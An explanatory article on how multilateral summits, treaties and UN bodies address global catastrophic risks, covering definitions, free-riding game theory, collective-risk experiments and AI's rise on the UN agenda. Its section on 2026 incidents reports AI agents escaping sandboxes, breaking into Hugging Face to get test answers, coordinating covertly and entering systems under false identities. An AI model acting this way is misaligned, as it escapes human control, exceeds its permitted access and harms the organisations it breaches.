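# The role of multilateral summits in reducing global catastrophic risks

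## Global catastrophic risks and the kinds of meeting that address them

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human well-being worldwide. The usual examples are nuclear war, severe pandemics, extreme climate change, the impact of a large asteroid and the loss of human control over artificial intelligence (AI). One state alone cannot remove most of these risks, and since 1945 governments have tried to manage them together through the United Nations (UN), treaties and summits. A summit is a meeting at which heads of state or government, or ministers standing in for them, try to reach agreement. Multilateral summits range in size from the seven countries of the G7 to all 193 members of the UN.

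A few of these meetings can create obligations in international law. Most produce statements that governments are free to ignore, though doing so can hurt them politically.

### What counts as catastrophic

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković first defined the term in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book they edited in 2008. They suggested that roughly 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss would count as a global catastrophe. Later writers proposed much higher thresholds. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025) describes a 2016 proposal that required the deaths of at least 10 per cent of the world's population, and a 2022 proposal that required the deaths of 25 per cent together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food supply.

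The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies, settled on a working definition of global catastrophic risks for their joint briefing, *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023). The briefing describes them as events that could cause disaster beyond the control of governments and the private sector. Such events could kill at least 10 per cent of the world's population or alter humanity's future course, but humanity could still recover. Stauffer and colleagues admit that the 10 per cent figure is arbitrary.

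Whether COVID-19 counts as a global catastrophe can depend on the threshold used. It killed an estimated 6 to 20 million people, and on the higher estimates it was a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Ćirković's measure. The 2023 definition requires the deaths of ten per cent of the world's population, or about 800 million people, which is roughly 40 to 130 times the toll of COVID-19. Even the influenza pandemic of 1918 killed only 5.4 per cent of the world's population at the time, on the highest estimate of 100 million deaths. Governments have therefore learned almost everything they know about managing such risks from events well below the 2023 threshold.

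An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently destroying humanity's prospects. The second half of that definition comes from philosophy. Bostrom wrote in 2002 of outcomes that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life, which would include a permanent worldwide tyranny even if most people survived it. Stauffer and colleagues define existential risk more narrowly, as extinction or the irreversible collapse of society worldwide. Taken literally, their definitions of global catastrophic and existential risk do not overlap, since the first requires that recovery be possible and the second that it be impossible. Sundaram and Mani instead treat existential risks as the most severe kind of global catastrophic risk. Their usage is more practical here because the same meetings deal with existential risks and less severe catastrophic ones. Diplomats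 negotiating about biological weapons, for example, do not separate pathogens that might kill a tenth of humanity from those that might kill everyone.

The main risks are these:

- Nuclear war would kill people in the target cities and could then starve far more, up to 5 billion on one estimate that Stauffer and colleagues cite, because smoke would block sunlight and ruin harvests.
- Pandemics can arise naturally, or from an engineered pathogen that someone releases by accident or on purpose.
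- Advanced AI could do catastrophic harm through misuse, or because people lose control of systems whose goals differ from those their developers intended.
- Extreme climate change, with warming above 3°C, could bring conditions that Earth has not seen for millions of years, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026).
- Ecological collapse would undermine the soils, fresh water and living systems on which farming depends.
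- An asteroid more than a kilometre across could alter the global climate, though astronomers believe they have already found over 96 per cent of those near Earth.
- A very large volcanic eruption could cool the planet for a decade or more and cut food supplies for a billion people or more.

The likelihood of these catastrophes is disputed. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 6. He considered AI whose goals conflict with human ones the largest single source of risk, at about 1 in 10. Critics call these numbers subjective. Some volcanologists also object that Ord gave eruptions a chance of only 1 in 10,000, when the chance of an eruption of magnitude 7 or above is about 1 in 6 per century. But their figure covers all eruptions of that size, while Ord was estimating only the chance that an eruption destroys humanity's long-term potential.

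### Treaties and political commitments

When governments agree on a text, its legal force depends on whether they meant it as a treaty. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". A state formally consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty, which in many countries requires the legislature's approval. Once a treaty is in force, Article 26 of the Convention requires its parties to carry it out in good faith, and Article 27 bars them from using domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. A treaty generally does not bind states that have not joined it. For example, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) bans the possession of nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

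A political commitment is a promise by a state or a company that is not legally binding. A Council of Europe paper similarly distinguishes non-binding instruments, which "establish political commitments only", from treaties. An instrument's title does not reliably show which kind it is. The Paris Agreement of 2015 is a treaty, while the Pact for the Future, which UN members adopted in 2024, is a political commitment.

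Legally binding agreements can also lack enforcement. Rhodes and Kemp (2024) found in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, a survey that first appeared in 2019, that international law covers several of these hazards but usually has no clear means of making states comply.

### The kinds of meeting

The General Assembly is the only UN body in which every member state has a seat and a vote. Under the United Nations Charter of 1945, it may discuss almost any subject and make recommendations, though those on peace and security need two-thirds of the members present and voting. Its resolutions do not bind states, but it has firm powers over the UN itself. It approves the budget, sets each member's share of the costs and can create new bodies, as it did with the committee that now handles asteroid risk. The Charter ranks the Assembly below the Security Council in a crisis. The Assembly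 must refer any security question that needs action to the Council, and it may not make recommendations on a dispute that the Council is handling unless the Council asks.

UN summits and the Assembly's high-level meetings bring presidents, prime ministers or ministers to this same forum. Examples include the Summit of the Future, which produced the Pact, and the Assembly's September 2023 meeting on pandemic prevention, preparedness and response, which ended in a political declaration. The attendees' rank gives such texts more publicity and political weight but does not make them legally binding.

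The UN Security Council has only fifteen members, but Article 25 of the Charter commits every UN member to carry out its decisions. To use its strongest powers, the Council must first determine that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. It may then order economic sanctions or the cutting of communications and, if those are inadequate, authorise force. It has interpreted "threat to the peace" broadly, applying the phrase in 2014 to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, obliges all states to take measures to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. A treaty with the same terms would have taken years to ratify and would have bound only the states that joined it.

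The veto limits what the Council can do with this power. A substantive decision needs nine votes and the agreement of all five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), although by long practice an abstention does not block it. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council is only recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it is voting on sanctions or force, so a permanent member can veto such measures against itself. This is a serious weakness for nuclear risk because the five permanent members are also the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons. Sundaram and Mani point out that the Council has acted only against the spread of these weapons, never to enforce the five members' own duty to disarm.

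Treaties also have their own meetings. At periodic review conferences, the parties assess how a treaty is working and agree next steps; the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty normally hold one every five years. A conference of the parties, or COP, is the regular decision-making meeting of a convention's members. The best known is the yearly COP of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015. A COP can negotiate a new treaty, which binds the states that ratify it, but its ordinary decisions are seldom binding. In 2010, for instance, the COP of the Convention on Biological Diversity called for a halt to climate-related geoengineering that may affect biodiversity, except for small-scale research, until there was an adequate scientific basis for it. Rhodes and Kemp describe this as close to a moratorium in practice, but note that it is non-binding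 and that the United States, one of the most likely developers of the technology, is not a party to the convention.

The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO), has the unusual power to adopt health regulations that bind every member that does not opt out in time. The International Health Regulations, which require states to report dangerous outbreaks, work this way.

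The G7 and the G20 are not part of the UN and are not based on a treaty. The G7 is a group of large advanced economies, and the G20 adds major emerging ones such as China, India and Brazil. Their leaders meet every year and issue statements, such as the one on nuclear disarmament that the G7 published at Hiroshima in 2023. These statements are political commitments without legal force. Rhodes and Kemp acknowledge that the two groups' many declarations on climate change can still shape norms and build momentum.

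Finally, a government can invite others to a summit and then pass the role of host to another country. The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 work this way, as does a separate series on military uses of AI, held in The Hague in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. The host chooses the agenda and the guests, who may include companies, but it has no power to bind anyone.

### Consensus

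Most of these meetings try to decide by consensus, which means a text passes only if no participating state formally objects. The chair judges whether there is consensus. According to InforMEA, a UN-backed information service on environmental treaties, the chair usually asks the meeting whether it has reached consensus and, if nobody objects, declares the matter decided. Consensus is weaker than unanimity because a state may dislike parts of a text, let it pass and then explain its reservations for the record.

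The UN General Assembly prefers consensus but does not require it. According to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, the Assembly adopts roughly 80 per cent of its resolutions without a vote, because resolutions are only recommendations and states are more likely to act on a text they have all accepted. If one of the 193 member states objects, it can force a vote, which it may well lose. In forums that decide only by consensus, a single objection blocks the text. The UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons work this way, which is one reason supporters of new rules have also gone to the Assembly. In November 2024, 165 states there voted for a resolution on military AI and two voted against. However, the Global Challenges Foundation observes that the major military powers may not feel committed to the results of Assembly votes.

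### Which body deals with which risk

Rhodes and Kemp surveyed the institutions responsible for each hazard. Their survey predates the AI summits and the UN's newer AI bodies, so the rough outline below adds them.

| Risk | Where governments deal with it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Non-Proliferation Treaty review conferences; Security Council; talks between nuclear-armed states | Preparation for the aftermath of a large war |
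| Pandemics | World Health Assembly | Enforcement; weak national health systems |
| Biological weapons | Meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention | No system for verifying compliance |
| Extreme climate change | COPs of the climate convention | No mechanism for a sudden, irreversible shift |
| Ecological collapse | COPs of the biodiversity convention and others; UN Environment Programme | Little coordination between treaties |
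| Advanced AI | AI summits; UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI Governance | No global treaty |
| AI in weapons | UN talks in Geneva; General Assembly; military AI summits | No binding rules specific to it |
| Asteroid impact | UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space and two expert groups | Preparation for an impact that deflection fails to stop |
| Super-eruptions | No dedicated forum; scientific associations | No body with a mandate |
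| Solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the planet) | No dedicated forum; non-binding biodiversity decisions | No rules on civilian use |
| Unknown risks | No dedicated forum | No shared system for spotting them |

The attention each risk gets does not match its likelihood. Rhodes and Kemp put super-eruptions at about one every 17,000 years and globally catastrophic asteroid impacts at one every several hundred thousand. Yet asteroids have a UN committee, a warning network and a group of space agencies that plans deflection missions, while Sparks (2022), in *Supervolcanic eruption*, found that no organisation had a specific mandate for super-eruptions. A plausible explanation is that space agencies can do something about an asteroid, whereas nobody knows how to stop an eruption. That would justify spending less on preventing eruptions, but it is a poor reason to have no forum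 on preparedness, the only defence available.

A forum dedicated to one risk can also neglect the most catastrophic forms of that risk. Climate COPs focus on temperature goals and gradual change. Rhodes and Kemp found no arrangement for a rapid response if part of the climate system approached a tipping point, a threshold beyond which it shifts abruptly and often irreversibly. When they wrote, the Biological Weapons Convention had a support staff of three, compared with about 500 at the organisation that oversees the ban on chemical weapons.

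Dividing the work by cause creates a further difficulty, because different causes can lead to the same disaster. A nuclear war, a super-eruption or a large asteroid impact would darken the sky and cut harvests around the world, leaving governments with much the same problem of feeding their people. The forums in the table work to prevent or monitor particular hazards. Responding to a worldwide food shortage falls to general disaster-relief arrangements, which Rhodes and Kemp judged unlikely to be adequate on that scale.

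## Why states underprotect against shared risks, and what a meeting can change

Governments often do too little about a shared risk even when they agree that it is serious and have a forum for addressing it. One reason is that protection from a worldwide catastrophe is a global public good, which benefits all states whether or not they helped to provide it. Each state is therefore tempted to free-ride, leaving the cost to others.

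### Free-riding and thresholds

Suppose that each of ten states can pay $4 billion for a measure, such as a cut in emissions, that is worth $1 billion to every state, itself included. If all ten pay, each receives $10 billion in benefits and gains $6 billion after subtracting its own payment. But a state that doesn't pay while the other nine do gains $9 billion. Whatever the others do, a state that pays $4 billion gets back only $1 billion from its own payment, so it would be $3 billion better off not paying. If all ten states reason this way, none pays and none gains. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma. A promise to pay does not solve it, because each state would still gain $3 billion by breaking the promise.

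In another version of the example, the payments bring no gradual benefit, but a catastrophe will cost every state 10 unless all ten pay. If the other nine pay, a state loses 4 by paying and 10 by refusing, so paying is best. If any other state refuses, the catastrophe happens anyway, and paying only raises a state's loss from 10 to 14. This is a coordination game with two stable outcomes, one in which every state pays and one in which none does. Each state's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do, so a meeting can decide the outcome. Once the ten states have convinced each other that they will all pay, none of them has a reason to back out.

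That result depends on the states knowing the threshold. If the number of payers needed is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10, each payment lowers the chance of catastrophe by a tenth. This saves the payer 1 on average but costs it 4, so each state again does better by free-riding. Every payoff is exactly 10 lower than in the first example, so the states face the same dilemma.

| Version | Pays, as do the other nine | Refuses, other nine pay | Pays alone | Nobody pays |
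|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual benefit | +6 | +9 | −3 | 0 |
| Catastrophe unless all ten pay | −4 | −10 | −14 | −10 |
| Number of payers needed is uncertain (average result) | −4 | −1 | −13 | −10 |

Better science can help only if it is precise enough. If the number of payments needed is either 9 or 10, with equal probability, the tenth payment saves the payer 5 on average and is worth making. If the number could be 8, 9 or 10, again with equal probability, the tenth payment saves only about 3.3, and each state again does better by not paying.

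### Laboratory tests

Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the standard experiment in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). Students in groups of six each received €40. In each of ten rounds, they could put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account, but they couldn't discuss it. If the account reached €120, they kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability they knew in advance. When the probability was 90 per cent, five of ten groups reached the target. At 50 per cent one group in ten did, and at 10 per cent none did. The failures at the lower risks made some sense, since a player who paid a fair share of €20 ended up no better off, on average, than one who paid nothing in a group that failed. But half the groups failed at 90 per cent even though failure left a player who had paid nothing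 with only €4 on average.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students into groups of ten. Each player could add to the group's total by buying up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten at €1, and every chip bought paid all ten players €0.05. If the total fell below a threshold, each player lost about €15. Before buying, the players communicated by proposing a group target and pledging their own contributions, neither of which was binding. Half of the groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, while the other half knew only that it was between 100 and 200.

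Eighteen of the 20 groups that knew the threshold avoided the catastrophe, and in each of the other two a single player gave far less than promised. None of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold avoided it. They proposed higher targets than the other groups and pledged slightly more, but contributed roughly half as much, about 80 chips on average. Most of their members gave less than they had pledged, whereas 98 per cent of players who knew the threshold gave at least what they had pledged. Barrett and Dannenberg also tested uncertainty about the size of the loss, which made no significant difference.

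The prices explain the collapse. Between 100 and 200 chips, each additional expensive chip cut the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. The chip cost €1 but, including the €0.05, was worth about €0.20 to the buyer and €2 to the group.

Barrett and Dannenberg saw the same pattern in the climate talks. In 2009 governments agreed in Copenhagen to limit warming to 2°C and then pledged cuts too small to achieve it. The cases are similar, but the experiment cannot show that uncertainty was the main cause of the shortfall, since governments also disagreed about who should bear the cost.

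A follow-up by the same two economists in 2014 tested how much the uncertainty has to shrink for groups to succeed. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) recount in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* that every group failed when the threshold lay between 135 and 165 chips, or between 140 and 160. When it lay between 145 and 155, four groups in ten succeeded. This is roughly where one would expect a change, because an extra €1 chip was worth about €0.80 to its buyer with a range of 20 chips and €1.55 with a range of 10.

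Governments would start with a wide range of possible thresholds and might see it narrow later. Hurlstone and colleagues reproduced this with 240 participants in a version of Milinski's game. At first the threshold could be anything from $0 to $240. Halfway through, some groups learned that it lay between $84 and $156, and others that it lay between $108 and $132. Only the narrower range increased cooperation, and even that did not reliably prevent catastrophe. They also cite earlier evidence that people contribute more under an uncertain threshold than under none, so warnings about dangerous thresholds may still help. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026), which applies the same kind of game to climate change, pandemics and AI, adds that misinformation, as well as nature, can create this uncertainty.

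The Paris Agreement uses a different remedy, pledge and review, in which each country sets its own target and the others examine its progress. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested the idea on 195 students in groups of five. Each group could contribute up to 100 chips. If it contributed 50 or fewer, every player was certain to lose €20. Above 50, the risk of that loss fell steadily, reaching zero at 100. In some groups the players graded one another on the German school scale, either before contributing, midway or afterwards. The grades did not affect anyone's earnings.

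Review tended to raise groups' targets and pledges but had much less effect on what players gave. The largest difference came when players knew that grading would follow their final contributions. These groups gave 19 per cent more than groups without review, and their average risk of catastrophe was 62 per cent instead of 84 per cent. If review had no effect, a gap that large would still appear by chance about one time in nine, so the result is only suggestive. Free-riders also reduced the group's total by more than the chips they withheld, because other players gave less after seeing them hold back. Barrett and Dannenberg concluded that governments should keep pledge and review but add other measures.

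### From students to governments

Most of the players in these experiments were students with small sums at stake, and they may not behave as governments do. Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist, reviewed experiments on both political elites and ordinary people, and found in 2022 that the two groups responded significantly differently in only 19 of 162 comparisons. But Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, showed that most of the treatments had no detectable effect on either group. Only 30 of the 139 treatments they considered relevant significantly affected the elites, and the public responded differently in 19 of those 30. Thirty cases are too few to settle the matter, but they weaken the claim that students are a good substitute for officials.

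Studies comparing policymakers with students have found both similarities and differences. *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation* (2014) reports that 509 students and 92 members of the US policy elite had similar preferences about treaties. But according to UC San Diego's *Seasoned Policymakers Drive the Fairest Bargain of All*, experienced policymakers were more likely than students to reject low offers in experiments using the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. If diplomats behave this way at summits, a deal that would benefit every country could still fail because some consider it unfair.

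Policymakers may also be harder to persuade with science. At the 2015 Paris climate conference, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues showed policymakers and negotiators a summary of climate models' forecasts (*COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts*, 2017). The participants gave the forecasts less weight than their own earlier beliefs. According to Todesco's *It's Hard to Affect Policymakers with Climate Science Information*, more than half of the 217 participants were negotiators, and the forecasts influenced the group less than they did informed members of the public. A negotiator may doubt even a precise scientific estimate, whereas students in a laboratory simply accept that the threshold is 150 chips.

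Real negotiations also differ from the experiments because states are unequal in size and wealth and deal with one another for decades. Barrett and Dannenberg note that countries state their climate pledges in different units, which makes the pledges hard to compare, and that when some countries cut emissions, polluting industries can move to others. The experiments are therefore better evidence about which conditions help cooperation than about how often summits will succeed.

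### Total effort, weakest links and single best efforts

States' temptation to free-ride also depends on how their contributions combine. Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) distinguishes three types of global public goods: those that depend on the combined efforts of all states, those that depend on the states that contribute the least, and those that depend on a single best effort. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) uses the same distinction in *Providing global public goods to manage interdependence* (2024) and matches risks to each type.

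Limiting climate change depends on total effort, because a tonne of greenhouse gas has the same effect wherever it comes from. Free-riding is worst for this kind of problem, since any country's cuts can substitute for another's. The countries that did most to cause climate change are often not the ones that will suffer most, so UNDP expects an agreement to require payments from richer states to poorer ones.

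Disease control depends on the weakest link. Wild polio survives only in small areas of Afghanistan and Pakistan, but it can spread again as long as it survives anywhere. UNDP cites an estimate that the benefits of eradicating smallpox were more than 100 times the cost. If all states had similar means and interests, none would have a reason to hold back, because its own failure would leave it exposed too. In practice, states usually fall short because they lack money or skill. Richer states can supply both, but each would prefer that another one paid. During the COVID-19 pandemic, rich countries had a selfish reason to help poorer ones control the virus, but UNDP argues that the shared cost of doing so created a new free-rider problem.

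A country that is a weak link may also have a reason to hide its problem. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, several rich countries banned flights from there. Other governments could easily conclude that it is safer to stay quiet about an outbreak.

Deflecting an asteroid takes a single best effort. One successful mission would protect everyone, and the United States has already changed an asteroid's orbit in a test. A country with the technology would probably act alone to save itself, so this type of protection is the easiest to provide when the threat is obvious. But if only one state is capable, it may be unwilling to act. A review of *Why Cooperate?* warns that when several states are capable, each may try to leave the cost to another. Scientific discoveries, including the research behind vaccines, also depend on a single best effort.

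Other risks fit more than one category. If one careless developer could lose control of an AI system and cause a worldwide disaster, safety would depend on the weakest link, but discovering a reliable method for controlling such systems would depend on the single best effort. The first problem calls for a meeting to bring every capable state up to a common standard, and the second for a meeting to pool research. UNDP counts the spread of nuclear weapons among the weakest-link problems, since one state can undo the restraint of the rest. Preventing war between states that already have the weapons is closer to what Barrett calls mutual restraint, in which states agree on what they ought not to do.

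### Why rare disasters get too little weight

Governments also neglect measures that would benefit their own citizens enough to justify the cost, which free-riding cannot explain. Adam Day (2024), in *The Summit of the Future is a Chance to ‘Human Proof’ Our...*, blames several habits of mind. One is present bias, the tendency to favour the present even when the later harm is much larger. Day thinks democracies are most prone to it because of elections. People also judge risks by what they have experienced, and nobody has experienced a global nuclear war. Lastly, their concern does not grow in proportion to the severity of a disaster.

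A catastrophe with a 1 per cent chance of happening each year has about a 63 per cent chance of happening at least once in a century, but only about a 4 per cent chance during a four-year term of office. A government that prepares for it will probably bear the cost and leave the benefit to a successor.

Present bias can also undo the advantage of a known threshold. In the example above, each state would pay 4 to avoid losing 10 as long as the others paid. If the loss is 20 years away and governments discount the future by 5 per cent a year, they value avoiding it at only about 3.8, so paying 4 is no longer worthwhile, even for a state that fully trusts the other nine. Some discounting is reasonable, because money spent on prevention could have gone to other good uses. Present bias means discounting more than such reasons justify, and people disagree about how much discounting is justified.

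In the experiments in *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation*, more patient people were more likely to favour treaties with many members and larger long-term benefits. But present bias does not affect every risk equally. Governments pay for asteroid surveys, even though a catastrophic impact is among the least likely disasters on the list.

### What a meeting can supply

A summit cannot change how the climate or a virus behaves, but it can change what governments expect of each other and what they gain by cooperating. It can offer five main things:

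- Shared expectations matter most when the states face a coordination game. In one experiment that Hurlstone and colleagues describe, the software made three poor players in each group pay the maximum in the first three rounds while three rich players paid nothing. The groups tended to stay in that pattern afterwards. When the players could announce their plans, the rich ones promised to make up the difference and the groups were much more likely to avoid catastrophe. Communication has limits, though: in the experiment behind *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, it improved results overall but did not move the determined free-riders.
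- Deadlines make delay visible. Hurlstone and colleagues also describe a test in which groups had to reach an interim target halfway through. Contributions rose as the target approached and then dropped sharply, but the groups were modestly more likely to reach the final one.
- Information can concern the risk itself or what other states have done about it, and its presentation matters. The negotiators in Paris gave more weight to the climate forecasts when they saw the individual models' estimates as well as the overall range.
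- Linked bargains attach a second benefit or penalty to cooperation, such as access to trade, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did. The method is not reliable. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, found that linking trade to a public good can help or hurt, depending on how much the states stand to gain from each.
- Reputation gives a government a reason to avoid looking like the one that let the others down. The pledge-and-review experiment suggests that this affects what governments promise more than what they do.

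Summits cannot enforce cooperation. Apart from the Security Council, where the veto protects the most powerful states, no world body can force a government to do its share. Barrett (1999) observed that the best outcome for all may be unsustainable without a central authority. States that meet repeatedly can threaten to stop cooperating with any that cheat, but if they carry out that threat by raising their own emissions, they harm themselves too.

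Adding penalties to an agreement can also discourage states from joining it. Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor describe a long line of research suggesting that leaders who are unsure whether their country will comply may avoid commitments that are hard to meet, especially enforceable ones. But the 2014 experiments with students and policy elites found that an enforcement mechanism made participants more willing to ratify a trade treaty. Both could be true, because a government that worries more about other countries' compliance than its own can find a penalty reassuring.

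Barrett (2016), in *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation*, argues that states find it hard to cooperate voluntarily or to enforce agreements, but relatively easy to coordinate. Negotiators can therefore look for rules that each state will want to follow once enough others do. Barrett and Dannenberg cite the MARPOL treaty as an example. It reduced oil pollution from tankers through technical standards that countries had more reason to adopt as others did. They acknowledge that climate change is more complex, but expect such strategies to work better than fear of catastrophe alone.

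## How a risk gets onto the agenda

A meeting can change what governments expect of each other about a risk only if somebody gets that risk onto the agenda, and leaders have little time. AsiaOne's *World leaders meet at UN as their planet grapples with war, division* (2026) reports that the leaders who gathered in September 2026 faced wars in Iran, Gaza, Ukraine, Sudan, Congo and Myanmar, rising prices and the UN's shaky finances. A rare or unfamiliar risk therefore needs a sponsor with the power to schedule a discussion.

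### Who can put a risk on the agenda

The most direct route is through whoever runs the meeting. The presidency of the Security Council rotates monthly among its members in alphabetical order. France held it in September 2026, and its ambassador, Jérôme Bonnafont, presented the month's programme at a press conference (United Nations, 2026). The Council had to hold some meetings to take decisions, such as whether to renew sanctions on Sudan, and others to review situations at set intervals, as it does for Afghanistan. France could freely choose only the thematic debates, on subjects such as terrorism.

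If a member objects to the agenda, the Council holds a procedural vote, which needs nine members in favour and cannot be vetoed. A permanent member therefore cannot keep a subject off the agenda by itself.

Summit hosts have more freedom to set the agenda. In November 2026 Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. Participants urged support for an international initiative to keep the most capable models under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). But the summit closed with a call for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, a priority that a richer host might not have chosen.

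The UN Secretary-General can raise a risk without waiting for a government. Article 99 of the UN Charter lets him bring to the Security Council any matter that he thinks may threaten international peace, but Secretaries-General have seldom used this power and rely more on speeches and reports. On 16 September 2026, six days before world leaders arrived in New York, António Guterres told reporters that there were "three existential threats": runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities. He devoted nearly half his remarks to AI, according to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026). Few people expect inequality to end humanity, so Guterres was using "existential" loosely, and his wording is better evidence of AI's political importance than of how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

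Groups of states can also draft a resolution, collect supporters and submit it to the General Assembly for adoption. In March 2024, for example, the Assembly adopted without a vote a resolution on AI that the United States had drafted and more than 120 countries had co-sponsored. A resolution takes longer to arrange than a Security Council debate, but its effect can last longer because the Assembly can use it to request regular reports or schedule further meetings. Interest in a Council debate may end with the president's month in office unless a later president takes up the subject.

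An incident can also force leaders to address a subject they would otherwise have ignored, as the Ebola epidemic did in 2014, but someone still has to call a meeting.

### The rise of AI at the UN

AI reached the Security Council because Britain chose the topic for its presidency in July 2023. James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, chaired the meeting. ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reports that China said AI should not become a "runaway horse", while the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. Several other members later called meetings on AI. Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council, lists the earlier meetings in this table from its *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025).

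| Date | Who called the meeting | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | United Kingdom | First formal meeting on AI |
| December 2023 | Albania and the United Arab Emirates | Informal meeting on AI, hate speech and disinformation |
| December 2024 | United States | Second formal meeting on AI |
| September 2025 | South Korea | High-level debate on AI |
| 2 September 2026 | France and Latvia | Informal dialogue on using AI to resolve conflicts |
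| 23 September 2026 | France | Briefing on the risks of frontier AI |

South Korea made AI the main event of its Council presidency, and the country's president, Lee Jae Myung, addressed the Council, according to the official United Nations summary. The warnings also became more dramatic. Britain's deputy prime minister said in the same debate that superintelligence was "on the horizon" (Lammy, *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*). The General Assembly took up AI in the same week. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes the meetings as part of a major UN effort to assess the technology and consider curbs on it.

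A year later AI was one of the main subjects of the Assembly's annual debate. It came up in 128 of 194 speeches, or about two-thirds, compared with five delegations in 2022, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), published by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. That is a large rise for four years, although the starting point was unusually low because the 2022 debate took place about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The count also treats a passing reference the same as a detailed proposal.

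### The incidents of 2026

Much of the concern in September 2026 was about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer without a person approving each step. In July, OpenAI was testing some of its agents in sandboxes, closed environments meant to cut them off from the internet. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to get the answers to the exercise they had been set. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, dates the episode to 9–13 July in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026). Shortly before the Council met, the UN's scientific panel on AI explained that the agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over the five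 days.

OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also been involved in an earlier incident, in May, at RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests. Barrot describes a second series of accidents, in which versions of Claude entered a company's infrastructure without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities, although they were not supposed to have internet access.

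On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Barrot thought it naive to assume governments knew about every incident.

These cases are strong evidence that leading companies could not reliably contain their agents, but weaker evidence about catastrophic risk. At Hugging Face, for instance, the agents were trying to cheat on a test, and nobody reported deaths or lasting damage. But the agents got past safeguards their developers had built to contain them, and developers will need such safeguards even more for systems that could do much greater harm.

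The incidents alone did not bring AI before the Council. Seven weeks after the Hugging Face break-in ended, Bonnafont's programme for September included no meeting on the dangers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time. The only AI event he listed was the dialogue on using the technology to resolve conflicts. None of the first six reporters to question him asked about AI. Then, on 14 September, a French diplomatic source said the Council would probably meet on AI the following week, according to Boursorama's *IA* (2026). France had the presidency only until the end of the month, and the Assembly was about to bring ministers from around the world to New York. If a less interested country had been presiding, the same incidents might not have led to a meeting.

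### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

Barrot chaired the meeting, the Council's first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. He later wrote that he called it because of the summer's incidents. He argued that they showed models could act outside the limits their designers had set, and so posed a real threat.

The Council deals with international peace and security, so France also had to explain why a technology made by private companies was the Council's business. It argued that AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical expertise that can serve peaceful or harmful ends. This ties AI to dangers the Council already handles, such as terrorists acquiring biological weapons. The argument is enough to justify a discussion, but the Council can use its coercive powers only if it finds a threat to the peace, and it has not worked out when AI would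 qualify as one.

Four outside speakers briefed the Council. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of their requests:

- Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He also called for governments to license frontier AI, Stanciuc reports.
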